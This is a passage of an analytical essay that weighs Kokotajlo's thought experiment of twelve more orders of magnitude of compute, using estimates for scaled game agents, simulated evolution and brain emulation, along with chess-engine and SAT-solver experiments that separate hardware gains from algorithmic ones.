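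Growth in training compute may well slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027, after which they would need to add chips faster to keep up the pace. The estimates are also uncertain because companies rarely publish their figures. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

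Of the three designs, Amp looks most like what people went on to build. Language models now routinely search the web, run code, keep notes and hand parts of a job to other copies of themselves. In games, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on the language model Gemini. Gemini also invents tasks for the agent and rewards it for completing them, so the agent can learn new skills in an unfamiliar virtual world. These separate uses of one model resemble the functions in Kokotajlo's library. But most of these systems improved because developers trained the underlying model to use tools, not because anyone bred thousands of bureaucracies. The closest relative of his evolutionary stage is AlphaEvolve, a system that breeds computer programs and scores them automatically.

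Researchers have also built general game players, though not in the way Kokotajlo proposed. *NitroGen* (2026) extracted players' actions from 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos covering more than 1,000 games, and trained a network to imitate them. On games the network had not seen, starting from it raised the success rate by up to 52% in relative terms compared with training from scratch, which could mean a rise from 25% to 38%. This is direct evidence of the transfer between games that he hoped for. The training used at most about 40 hours of video per game on average, whereas DeepMind gave each AlphaStar agent up to 200 years of play.

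ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that plays games with a keyboard and mouse and was trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other data. The company reports that it roughly doubled the previous best success rate on open-ended Minecraft tasks and came close to human beginners in 3D web games it had never played. *SIMA 2* reports that its agent substantially closes the gap with human players and copes well with new environments. Both results come from the developers' own tests, and playing near a beginner's level is still far from being superhuman at all games.

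*GameWorld* (2026), which introduces a common benchmark for such agents, lists several more. One of them, Lumine, transfers its skills between 3D worlds with some extra training on each game. In WebGym, a collection of 300,000 realistic web tasks, training on more varied environments improved performance on unfamiliar ones, which supports the idea behind OmegaStar's 30,000 games. But the recent agents rely heavily on human recordings or on models that had already learned from human text, so they aren't evidence of what an enlarged AlphaStar would learn from play alone. They do suggest that a general game player could be built with far less than 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

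Fewer results support Skunkworks, partly because engineers often use machine learning to avoid heavy computation. They train a network on the results of a slow simulator, and the network gives approximate answers much faster. With the fairy's computers, they could run the simulator itself. Either way, the answers would contain the simulator's errors, so engineers would still need measurements.

### Why the record can't isolate compute

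It is tempting to treat the years since GPT-3 as the first quarter of the fairy's gift, since 3.2 is about a quarter of twelve. But methods changed at the same time. Suppose a measure of ability S depends on compute C and on the time t, in years, that researchers have had to improve their methods:

S = a·log10(C) + b·t

According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These two rates alone don't show how much of the rise came from compute and how much from better methods. Each tenfold increase in compute would have added 20 points if compute caused the whole rise, but only 2 if better methods contributed 12.6 points a year.

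The thought experiment adds twelve orders of magnitude of compute and holds t fixed. With a = 20, the index rises by 240 points, or 17 years of progress at the recent rate. With a = 2, it rises by 24 points, or less than two years of progress. A linear extrapolation over such a large range is unreliable, and the record doesn't show which value of a is closer to correct.

Comparing models from the same year might help isolate the effect of compute, since their developers had similar methods available, but methods may still differ between companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If so, the comparison reflects differences in methods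 as well as compute.

Compute and methods are also hard to separate because companies use compute to find better methods. Transformer describes how they use large amounts of it to test training recipes before they commit to a long and costly run. Part of what looks like progress in methods therefore came from having more compute. This supports the case for extra compute in the loose version of the thought experiment, where researchers get years to work with the new machines, but not in the strict version.

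### What a factor of ten might yield

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates the gains from each further tenfold increase in effective compute once AI systems match the best human researchers. One plausible way to use the increase is to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times faster and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its job, relative to the variation among human professionals in that job.

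In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th. Someone at two standard deviations ranks about 50,000th, at three 2,700th and at four 63rd. Someone at five would be slightly better than the best person in the field, and someone at six would be the best across 500 Earths. The post also describes a simpler measure, in which each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank twentyfold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. It treats standard deviations as the better measure beyond the human range, because the best Go programs seem to have pulled ahead of people faster than the ranking measure would predict.

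A Redwood Research post considers six orders of magnitude of software progress. It starts with 20,000 copies of an AI that each think 50 times faster than a person and do AI research about as well as the tenth-best human in the field. It ends with roughly 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, each about six standard deviations above the best humans. The post gives this workforce about a 50% chance of bringing about, within a year, a technological change as large as extreme versions of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom). All of these figures are open to dispute.

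The evidence for the 1.2 figure is thin, as the post acknowledges. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5, and it scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the LSAT (the American law school admission test), 0.5 higher on the SAT and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Each of three successive OpenAI reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) beat the one before by about one standard deviation in competitive programming, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. Other comparisons give higher figures. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, improved by about four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute during part of one training run. The weak correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a figure from two to six.

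This range matters little for a forecast of the next factor of ten in compute, but it matters a great deal over the fairy's twelve orders of magnitude. A gain of one standard deviation per order of magnitude adds up to 12 standard deviations, while a gain of six adds up to 72. According to the post, natural human variation probably runs out at around seven to nine standard deviations above the median. The estimate also starts from AI that matches top experts, and GPT-3 was far below that level.

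The post also counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. It puts recent growth in effective compute at about 15 times a year. If physical compute grew fivefold, as Epoch AI estimates, then better algorithms supplied the other factor of three, or about 40% of the growth measured in orders of magnitude. The thought experiment excludes that share because it increases only physical compute.

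If Epoch AI's figures are right, Grok 4 used a little over three times as much compute as Claude Opus 4, or half an order of magnitude more. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, that should make Grok 4 better by about 0.6 standard deviations if its methods were equally good. This is roughly the difference between the median person in a profession and someone at the 73rd percentile. Slightly worse training methods could cancel that lead, and so could an error in the "speculative" compute estimate for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4's unremarkable results are therefore poor evidence that extra compute has stopped helping.

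## Cost estimates for simulating evolution and brains

Kokotajlo's other two designs copy nature, in case today's neural networks lack some ingredient of intelligence that scaling would never supply. Human brains would have that ingredient, so a project could look for it by simulating evolution or a brain. He calls the evolution design Crystal Nights, after a short story by Greg Egan, and the brain design Neuromorph.

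### Rerunning evolution

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes Crystal Nights, in which engineers build a planet-sized virtual world with more realistic physics than any video game and fill it with primitive creatures that have a wide variety of bodies and minds. Each creature has a virtual genome, a library of code modules that it mixes with its partner's when it reproduces. The engineers then run the world for a billion simulated years if necessary.

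For the compute, Kokotajlo borrows Cotra's estimate of all the computing that animals have done with their neurons since the first neurons appeared:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation done over evolution starts with the first neurons, which appeared between 600 million and a billion years ago. That is 2 to 3 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down to 10^16. She then estimates how much computation nematodes do. Nematodes are tiny worms, and between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and she allows each worm 10,000 FLOP per second. Together the worms do about 10^25 FLOP per second. Seven billion humans at 10^15 each would do almost as much, 7 × 10^24, but for most of history there were few humans or none, so she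 treats the average ancestor as a worm.

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes the evolution estimate as a soft upper bound. If engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, they should need no more compute than it used. Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast, which centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes that date as no longer plausible, but the date depended on much besides the evolution estimate. An earlier estimate by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, as Kokotajlo converts it, runs from 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, and even the low end is a thousand times Kokotajlo's budget.

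Performing 10^35 FLOP at 10^25 FLOP per second would take about 300 years. Crystal Nights therefore has to be a million times more efficient than evolution.

### Closing a gap of a million

Kokotajlo gives a figure for only one of his proposed savings. Starting with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually might save one or two orders of magnitude of compute. It could save far more if the simulation leaves out the worms. Simulating 100,000 animals for ten million years, with each brain using as much compute as a human's (10^15 FLOP per second), would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which fits within the compute budget. Ten million years is roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of gorillas.

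Crystal Nights requires someone to supply the first animals. Nobody knows how to specify a working ape brain, and anyone who did would already have most of what the simulation is supposed to find.

A simulation can also save compute by removing biological limits. Real brains use a lot of energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Simulated neurons can be perfectly reliable and use none of the creature's energy. Simulated creatures can also come back after they die, or pass their trained networks on to their offspring, which then don't have to learn everything again.

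The engineers could also intervene in evolution directly by stopping contests that benefit individuals but not the species, such as the competition for bigger antlers, and by disturbing a species that has stopped improving. Kokotajlo also suggests a higher mutation rate, though this has a limit. If each offspring receives U harmful mutations on average, the share that receives none is e^(-U). That is 37% when U is 1 and about 0.005% when U is 10, at which point selection can hardly preserve earlier improvements.

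His last suggestion is to select for reasoning, for example by scattering monoliths around the landscape that dispense food to any creature that solves a puzzle. He compares this to dog breeding, which changed dogs much faster than natural selection changes wolves. A standard formula from genetics gives an idea of the gain:

R = h² · S

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives the improvement per generation (R) from how far the chosen parents are above average (S) and the share of the variation that offspring inherit (h²). If h² is 0.5, a breeder who uses only the top 10% has parents about 1.75 standard deviations above average and gains 0.88 per generation. If cleverer animals in the wild have only slightly more young, so that parents are 0.01 standard deviations above average, the gain is 0.005. With these invented numbers, breeding is 175 times faster. However, breeders mostly recombine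 variation that already exists. Over longer periods, progress depends on new mutations, which stronger selection doesn't produce.

If the starting point saves a factor of 30 and selection saves a factor of 175, everything else would have to save a factor of about 190. That isn't absurd, but the savings overlap. Giving organisms brains that use no energy and rewarding them for solving puzzles both work by making intelligence more advantageous, so they shouldn't both be counted in full. Kokotajlo's case amounts to "maybe that's doable", and nobody has measured any of these factors in a simulation that produced anything intelligent.

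*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* also points out that we don't know how to specify a space of designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. If the virtual genome can only vary the number and size of a network's layers, no amount of breeding will produce a brain that rewires itself as it grows. DNA could evidently encode such a brain, but only with the help of the chemistry that turns DNA into an animal. I think this is a more serious problem for Crystal Nights than the factor of a million, because extra compute doesn't solve it.

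### Whether evolution was lucky

The 10^41 FLOP figure assumes that one run of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom question whether our own history supports this. A planet's intelligent inhabitants would find that evolution took 10^41 FLOP whether intelligence evolved on every planet with animals or on only one in a million. Observers always live where intelligence evolved, so its success on their planet is no evidence that it was likely.

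If each run takes 10^41 FLOP and succeeds with probability p, a project needs 1/p runs on average, so the expected compute is 10^41/p FLOP. If p is one in a million, that is 10^47 FLOP.

Restarting from scratch may be a poor strategy, though. Suppose intelligence requires n unlikely steps in a fixed order. While success remains improbable, the chance of completing all of them grows as the n-th power of the time available. With six steps, doubling the number of runs doubles the chance of success, but doubling the length of a single run multiplies it by 64. In the median scenario of economist Robin Hanson's model, about one expanding civilisation arises per 10^20 planets. To overcome odds like that with six steps, a run would have to be roughly 2,000 times longer (10^(20/6)). With three steps, it would have to be about five million times longer, and with twelve, only about 50 times.

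Ahuja and Schmidt report a similar analysis by the forecaster Ege Erdil, who concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude and may be zero. Steps before the first neurons, such as the origin of life, don't matter because the simulation starts after them. Erdil also argues that the abilities relevant to general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years. In Hanson's model, the unlikely steps are hundreds of millions of years apart on average, and the last one was around 300 million years ago, so the last ten million years may not contain any.

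That is only an average, and an unlikely step can happen in a short period. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because they became clever independently of us and we would be here to notice whether or not they had. They suggest that the evolution of clever animals isn't extremely unlikely. But neither invented writing or machinery, so they don't show how likely clever animals are to evolve into something like humans. If Crystal Nights starts with large-brained animals to save compute, that is the part of evolution it has to reproduce.

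### The cost of a world to live in

Cotra's product counts neurons and nothing else. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that those neurons belonged to animals in a complex environment, which a simulation would also have to compute. He is unsure how large the error is but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude. The estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt collected certainly differ by that much:

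| What the estimate covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Extra for one computer running Minecraft throughout | 5 × 10^27 |
| Extra for a computer running a model of the atmosphere throughout | 4 × 10^29 |
| Everything Earth's energy supply could have computed, after deductions (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Every atom in every organism and its surroundings, at one FLOP per second | 10^60 |

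The Minecraft figure is negligible only because it covers a single computer showing the world to one player. That computer uses about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. If each of 10^21 worms needed its own world of that quality, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. For an animal with a human-sized brain, the same computer would add only 0.05% to the 10^15 FLOP per second needed to simulate the brain. The environment could therefore account for most of the compute in a world full of worms but a negligible share in a world of 100,000 apes.

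The atomic estimate allots one FLOP per second to each atom, which is far too little to simulate one, and there is no reason to think that every atom in every organism mattered. The energy estimate looks more solid, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Erdil started from that minimum and made deductions for inefficiency and for energy that life never used.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human body or brain, and got 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the answer depends almost entirely on how much of the Earth's energy one assumes went into computing. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. A brain does perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, so at its efficiency a billion years of that energy would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The method also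 limits only how much computing nature did, and a simulation may need more, because a computer has to do arithmetic to simulate processes like rainfall that involve none in nature.

### Simulating a roughly scanned brain

Neuromorph skips evolution and starts from a scan of a person's brain. Engineers build a simulated brain that matches the scan as closely as possible, fill in whatever the scan doesn't show with random but biologically plausible details, and run it for a simulated year. Kokotajlo expects the first attempts to produce gibberish, so the engineers adjust the details and try again. He points out that children also learn from a starting point where their neurons are connected largely at random.

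His estimate uses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for how charged particles crossing a neuron's membrane produce its electrical spikes. It takes about 1.2 million FLOP to simulate one neuron for one second. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, so:

- one second of a brain takes about 10^17 FLOP;
- one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, takes about 3 × 10^24, which he rounds up to 10^25;
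- 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, each running for a year, take 10^10 × 10^25 = 10^35 FLOP.

The search can vary the neurons' properties, the rules by which they change, and how they start out. The result only has to be competent, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect it to be the person whose brain was scanned or even to seem particularly human.

### The worm objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the same method should already have worked on a worm. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating them for a day takes 302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second, or about 3 × 10^13 FLOP. A search with 100 generations of 100 worms takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which he priced at about $3. As far as he knew, nobody had a simulated worm as impressive as a real one, so he saw no reason to expect the method to do better with a human brain.

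Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the least likely of his five designs to succeed, though he still put its chance of success above 50%. He also argued that worms may be harder to simulate, neuron for neuron. Every *C. elegans* has the same 302 neurons in the same places with the same connections, so its genes could give each neuron its own instructions. The human genome is far too small to do that for 10^11 neurons, so it has to rely on general rules. Shah replied that even if worms were 100 times harder, the search would cost $300. Kokotajlo thought the factor might be 1,000, which would still make the cost only $3,000. The argument may be right about biology, but it doesn't explain why such a cheap experiment hadn't succeeded.

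Kokotajlo also replied that perhaps nobody had really tried. Neuroscientists want to understand the worm, and finding parameters that happen to make a model wriggle wouldn't teach them much. Shah pointed to researchers who had used an evolutionary search to set a worm model's parameters in 2005. They probably used much less than 3 × 10^17 FLOP, but they were evidently willing to search. They also reported various wormlike behaviours, which Kokotajlo suggested might already count as success.

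Part of the dispute is therefore about what a simulation must reproduce. The blog post that Shah cited required a simulation to preserve what an individual worm had learned. If researchers trained two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus and then scanned them, the simulated worms should differ in the same way. Neuromorph requires only a model that finds food and avoids harm as well as a worm does. Neither man had read enough of the literature to know whether such a model existed.

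Shah's more general objection survives this uncertainty. He listed some of the choices that Neuromorph leaves open:

- how the neurons connect to each other, and how signals from the senses reach them;
- which hormones to include, and whether that requires simulating the whole body;
- how to generate a new random brain, and whether it should resemble a baby's or an adult's.

If the engineers pick one option for each design choice, he expects the brain to produce gibberish forever, but if they search over all the options, they soon run out of compute. Ten choices with ten options each make 10^10 combinations, and testing them all would use the entire compute budget if a brain shows no sign of intelligence until all ten choices are right.

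Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work", meaning they tend to learn something even when the design is flawed. He therefore thought the search would probably find brains at least as good as ordinary networks of the same size, and then improve them. If he is right, partial successes would guide the search. He also argued that there can't be too many unknowns, because the human genome has little room for complicated instructions.

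The genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is little for a description of a brain but a lot for this search to find. Picking the best of 100,000 brains conveys at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), so a search that keeps only the winner of each generation gains at most 1.7 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, over 100,000 generations. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and a search that combines many survivors or follows a gradient can gain more information per generation. But a year of simulated life is a lot of compute for a single score, so most of the relevant details would have to come from the scan or from neuroscience.

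### More detailed neurons

*What more compute does for brain-like models*, a reply to Shah by a former neuroscientist, argues that neuroscience has already produced methods that would work with enough compute. Its main example is the Blue Brain Project, which built detailed simulations of rodent cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The writer is 95% confident that a scaled-up version would reach general intelligence with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, and gives simpler brain models about a 5% chance each. The writer thinks simulating half a human neocortex should be enough, because children who lose half their brain to surgery can recover close to normal abilities.

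The extra detail means the simulation needs more compute than Kokotajlo assumed. One Blue Brain model needs over 600 million equations for 31,000 neurons, or about 20,000 per neuron. Simulators of this type typically advance in steps of 0.025 milliseconds, or 40,000 steps per simulated second. Even at one FLOP per equation per step, a neuron takes 8 × 10^8 FLOP per second, nearly 700 times the Hodgkin-Huxley figure. Simulating a whole brain for a year would take at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so 10^35 FLOP would be enough for at most about 50 million such years instead of ten billion. That would still allow a substantial search. The model would also occupy around 100 petabytes of memory, all of which the computer would have to go through at every step, but the scenario also includes the necessary memory and bandwidth.

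Shah predicted that the scaled-up simulation would not be generally intelligent. A model can include every detail its builders thought might matter and still have many of the values wrong. The surgery argument is also weaker than it sounds, because an isolated sheet of simulated cortex lacks the natural wiring of the intact half-brain those children keep, as well as the deeper structures that help control attention, memory and motivation.

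For simulations of spiking neurons, which are simpler, the post estimates a total of only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That seems too low, because the post also gives a benchmark in which a graphics card took 1,000 seconds to simulate one second of 20 million neurons. At that card's peak speed, simulating 13 billion neurons for 15 years would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times more. Both figures are far below 10^35. Shah asked why anyone would bother, since people would already be using spiking networks if they beat ordinary ones. The writer agreed that they need perhaps 10 to 100 times more compute to train, and defended them only as something to try if the usual methods failed.

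### Simulated animals today

Simulated worms have improved since this exchange. In 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and their colleagues published a model of 136 of the worm's neurons connected to a simulated body. The simulated worm zigzags through virtual fluid towards a target, much as a real worm approaches food. This weakens Shah's claim that nobody had a worm that works, but the model reproduces one behaviour and includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons. The researchers also fitted it to recordings from real worms instead of relying on blind search.

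Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how the neurons' signals combine. A Princeton group stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. In 2023, it reported that the signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. A faster computer couldn't have revealed this without the recordings.

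The fruit fly is a more encouraging example. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Researchers turned the map into a simple simulation in which neurons differ only in their connections and the chemicals they release. It correctly predicted the roles of many neurons in feeding and grooming, so wiring alone can reveal much about what neurons do. At 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron, simulating the fly's brain takes less than 2 × 10^11 FLOP per second, which a single graphics card can supply, so the work was delayed by the lack of a map rather than a lack of compute.

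Recordings of neural activity and maps of neural wiring are both still scarce for mice. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, mapped about half a billion synapses in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain, and recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons there. Later that year, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. They had to estimate much of the wiring statistically because nobody has traced it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, treats recording neural activity and mapping wiring as problems alongside simulation.

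Measurement is the main limit for simulating worm and fly brains, while both measurement and compute limit simulation of a human brain. A trillion times more compute would remove the compute limit. It would also help trace neurons through microscope images, but it wouldn't speed up slicing the tissue, taking the images or recording from living cells. Neuromorph tries to get around the measurement limit by using search to fill in whatever nobody has measured, which can only work if a partly correct brain model scores noticeably better than a wrong one.

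## Old programs run on newer computers

Most of the evidence so far has come from theorems and from designs that nobody has built. Researchers can also run an old program unchanged on a newer computer and measure how much better it does. These speedups are roughly one to four orders of magnitude, which is tiny next to the fairy's, but we already know which later methods the old ones have to compete with.

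### A modern chess program on slow computers

Chess suits such tests because it has a long-established measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 200 Elo above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 Elo above should score about 91%.

In 1997, Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how well a modern program would have played on the ordinary computers of the time. He had Stockfish 8, which searches through possible moves and judges positions by hand-written rules, play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine, then matched those limits to the speeds of old processors.

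The chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a computer from 2019, about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop, and 2,850, Kasparov's level, at the speed of a 100 MHz processor from 1994. A home computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to write the program.

Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that enough compute is available but algorithms don't use it well. He estimates the overhang in chess at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years. Forecasters care about overhangs because training a neural network takes far more compute than running it, so an algorithm discovered late could quickly run on a great many existing machines. Hippke found a smaller overhang for programs that use neural networks. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as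 Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and old machines don't have enough memory to run a large network.

Hippke repeated the experiment a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time publishing his steps. He started at 17.5 million positions per move and halved the number twelve times, playing 100 to 1,000 games at each step. Every fourth step looks like this:

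| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain from 16 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 899 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 403 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 97 |

The last doubling added only 14 points. A trillionfold increase in compute is about 40 doublings, so unless the gains start growing again, it would add at most 560 points to Stockfish 8 and probably far less. Some of this flattening is specific to Stockfish 8. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8's gains fell below that at about one million.

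According to the new figures, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, three years later than in the first version. Programs of the time didn't reach that level on home computers until about 2006. AI Impacts, a research group, also gives 2006 as the year the best program's rating passed the best human's, though it relies on the same Swedish rating list as Hippke.

The 1997 date is uncertain because it depends on how much time the program has for each move. Hippke cites a speed of 6,200 positions a second for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. With three minutes a move, as in a serious tournament, it would examine 1.1 million positions, and Stockfish 8 has a rating of 3,205 at that number in the table. The overhang could therefore be larger than ten years. But Hippke kept memory constant, and a real computer from 1995 had much less of it. Human and computer ratings also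 come from largely separate pools of players, so a program with Kasparov's rating isn't necessarily as strong as he was.

### An old chess program on a fast computer

The thought experiment is about running an old program on a fast machine, whereas slowing down a modern program shows how much algorithms have improved. Hippke ran an old program on a modern computer in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), using Rebel 6, from a family of programs that were among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against a recent Stockfish on the same computer.

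That result shows that Rebel was much weaker but not how much weaker, because a program that loses every game could be close to a draw or far from one. Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times more compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became only about eight times faster.

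Hippke found that eight times more compute added 189 points to Stockfish 3. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so he concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms the rest. These figures are slightly inconsistent. Eight times more compute is three doublings, worth 63 points each. At that rate, five doublings, or 32 times more compute, would add about 315 points, which is less than either estimate of the gap. If the true gap is 315 points, hardware explains 60% of the progress.

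He played only games of 30 seconds or less, so longer games might give a different result. Some of the progress he credits to algorithms also took compute to produce. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network that had to be trained first. A 2013 program doesn't benefit from that training, even when it has more time per move.

### Why the two directions disagree

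Hippke ran these tests partly in response to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, wanted to separate three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed a pair of matches:

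- Run the old program on the computer of its day, and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it.
- Run the new program on the computer of its day, and find how much compute the old program needs to beat it.

Each match gives a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method needs to match the newer one. If C_old(s) and C_new(s) are the amounts of compute the two programs need to reach playing strength s, the gain is

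G(s) = C_old(s) / C_new(s).

G(s) may vary with strength. Suppose an old program has a rating of 2,400 on one unit of compute and gains 40 points per doubling, while a new one starts at 2,600 and gains 60. To reach 2,600, the old program needs five doublings and the new one needs none, so G(2,600) is 32. To reach 3,200, the old program needs twenty doublings and the new one needs ten, so G(3,200) is 1,024.

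Programs tend to differ in this way because programmers test their ideas on the computers they have. They keep a trick that wins games at that speed and drop one that would help only on a machine a thousand times faster. Most chess programs from before about 1996, for example, either couldn't use several processor cores or used them very inefficiently. The match on old hardware measures how much better the new program is at the task the old program was written for, while the match on new hardware also includes the effect of decades of adaptation to bigger machines.

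Christiano later used Hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. He estimated that modern algorithms could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have made winning more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But he also concluded that the old algorithms basically couldn't reach the 2015 standard of play on any amount of hardware, so software mattered far more at that level. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by comparing transformers with older LSTM networks.

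The thought experiment runs an old method on vastly more hardware, so it resembles Christiano's match on the new computer. In the match on the old computer, better algorithms appear to be worth only a factor of 50, so people who argue from that match will overestimate what unchanged methods can do.

Go is an even more extreme case, according to a commenter on Christiano's post. KataGo, a program built around a trained neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it simulates just one continuation per move. The commenter wrote that older Go programs can't reach that level even on large computing clusters, but that KataGo's underlying ideas are fairly old and mostly needed hardware fast enough to train networks. If so, more compute would have helped the old Go programs only a little, but would have greatly helped other ideas from the same period.

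Another commenter doubted that chess is representative of AI in general. Chess has a long record partly because progress was slow and steady and came from many small tricks. In some other fields, a single paper has cut the compute required by many orders of magnitude, while in others nearly all the progress has come from hardware.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson and colleagues studied several fields, including chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. They found that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement and that steady gains take exponentially growing compute. Their percentages come from historical data, so they don't isolate the effect of compute on an unchanged method. Stockfish 8's gains were not even steady, because the gain from each doubling of compute fell, unevenly, from 335 points at the slowest speeds to 14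 at the fastest.

### Logic solvers twenty years apart

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and tries either to find true or false values for the variables that make the formula true, or to prove that there are none. For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is true if a and c are both true. With n variables there are 2^n possible settings, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless as n grows, even on computers that are orders of magnitude faster.

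Practical solvers avoid most of this work. An older method called DPLL sets one variable, derives the values that this forces, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s, researchers improved on this with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After each contradiction, a CDCL solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a rule against that combination to the formula.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set up a contest between hardware and software. One team consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and the other of three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. For comparison, they also ran every solver on the computer of its own time:

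| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average, solving 94 problems against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

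The full table also shows how much the gains from hardware and software depend on each other. The old solvers averaged 53 problems on the old computer. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, which would make 121 if the gains were additive. New solvers on the new computer averaged 191. The remaining 70 problems, about half of the total improvement, required both new hardware and new software. The number of problems solved is a crude measure, since some problems are much harder than others, but the gap is large enough to matter.

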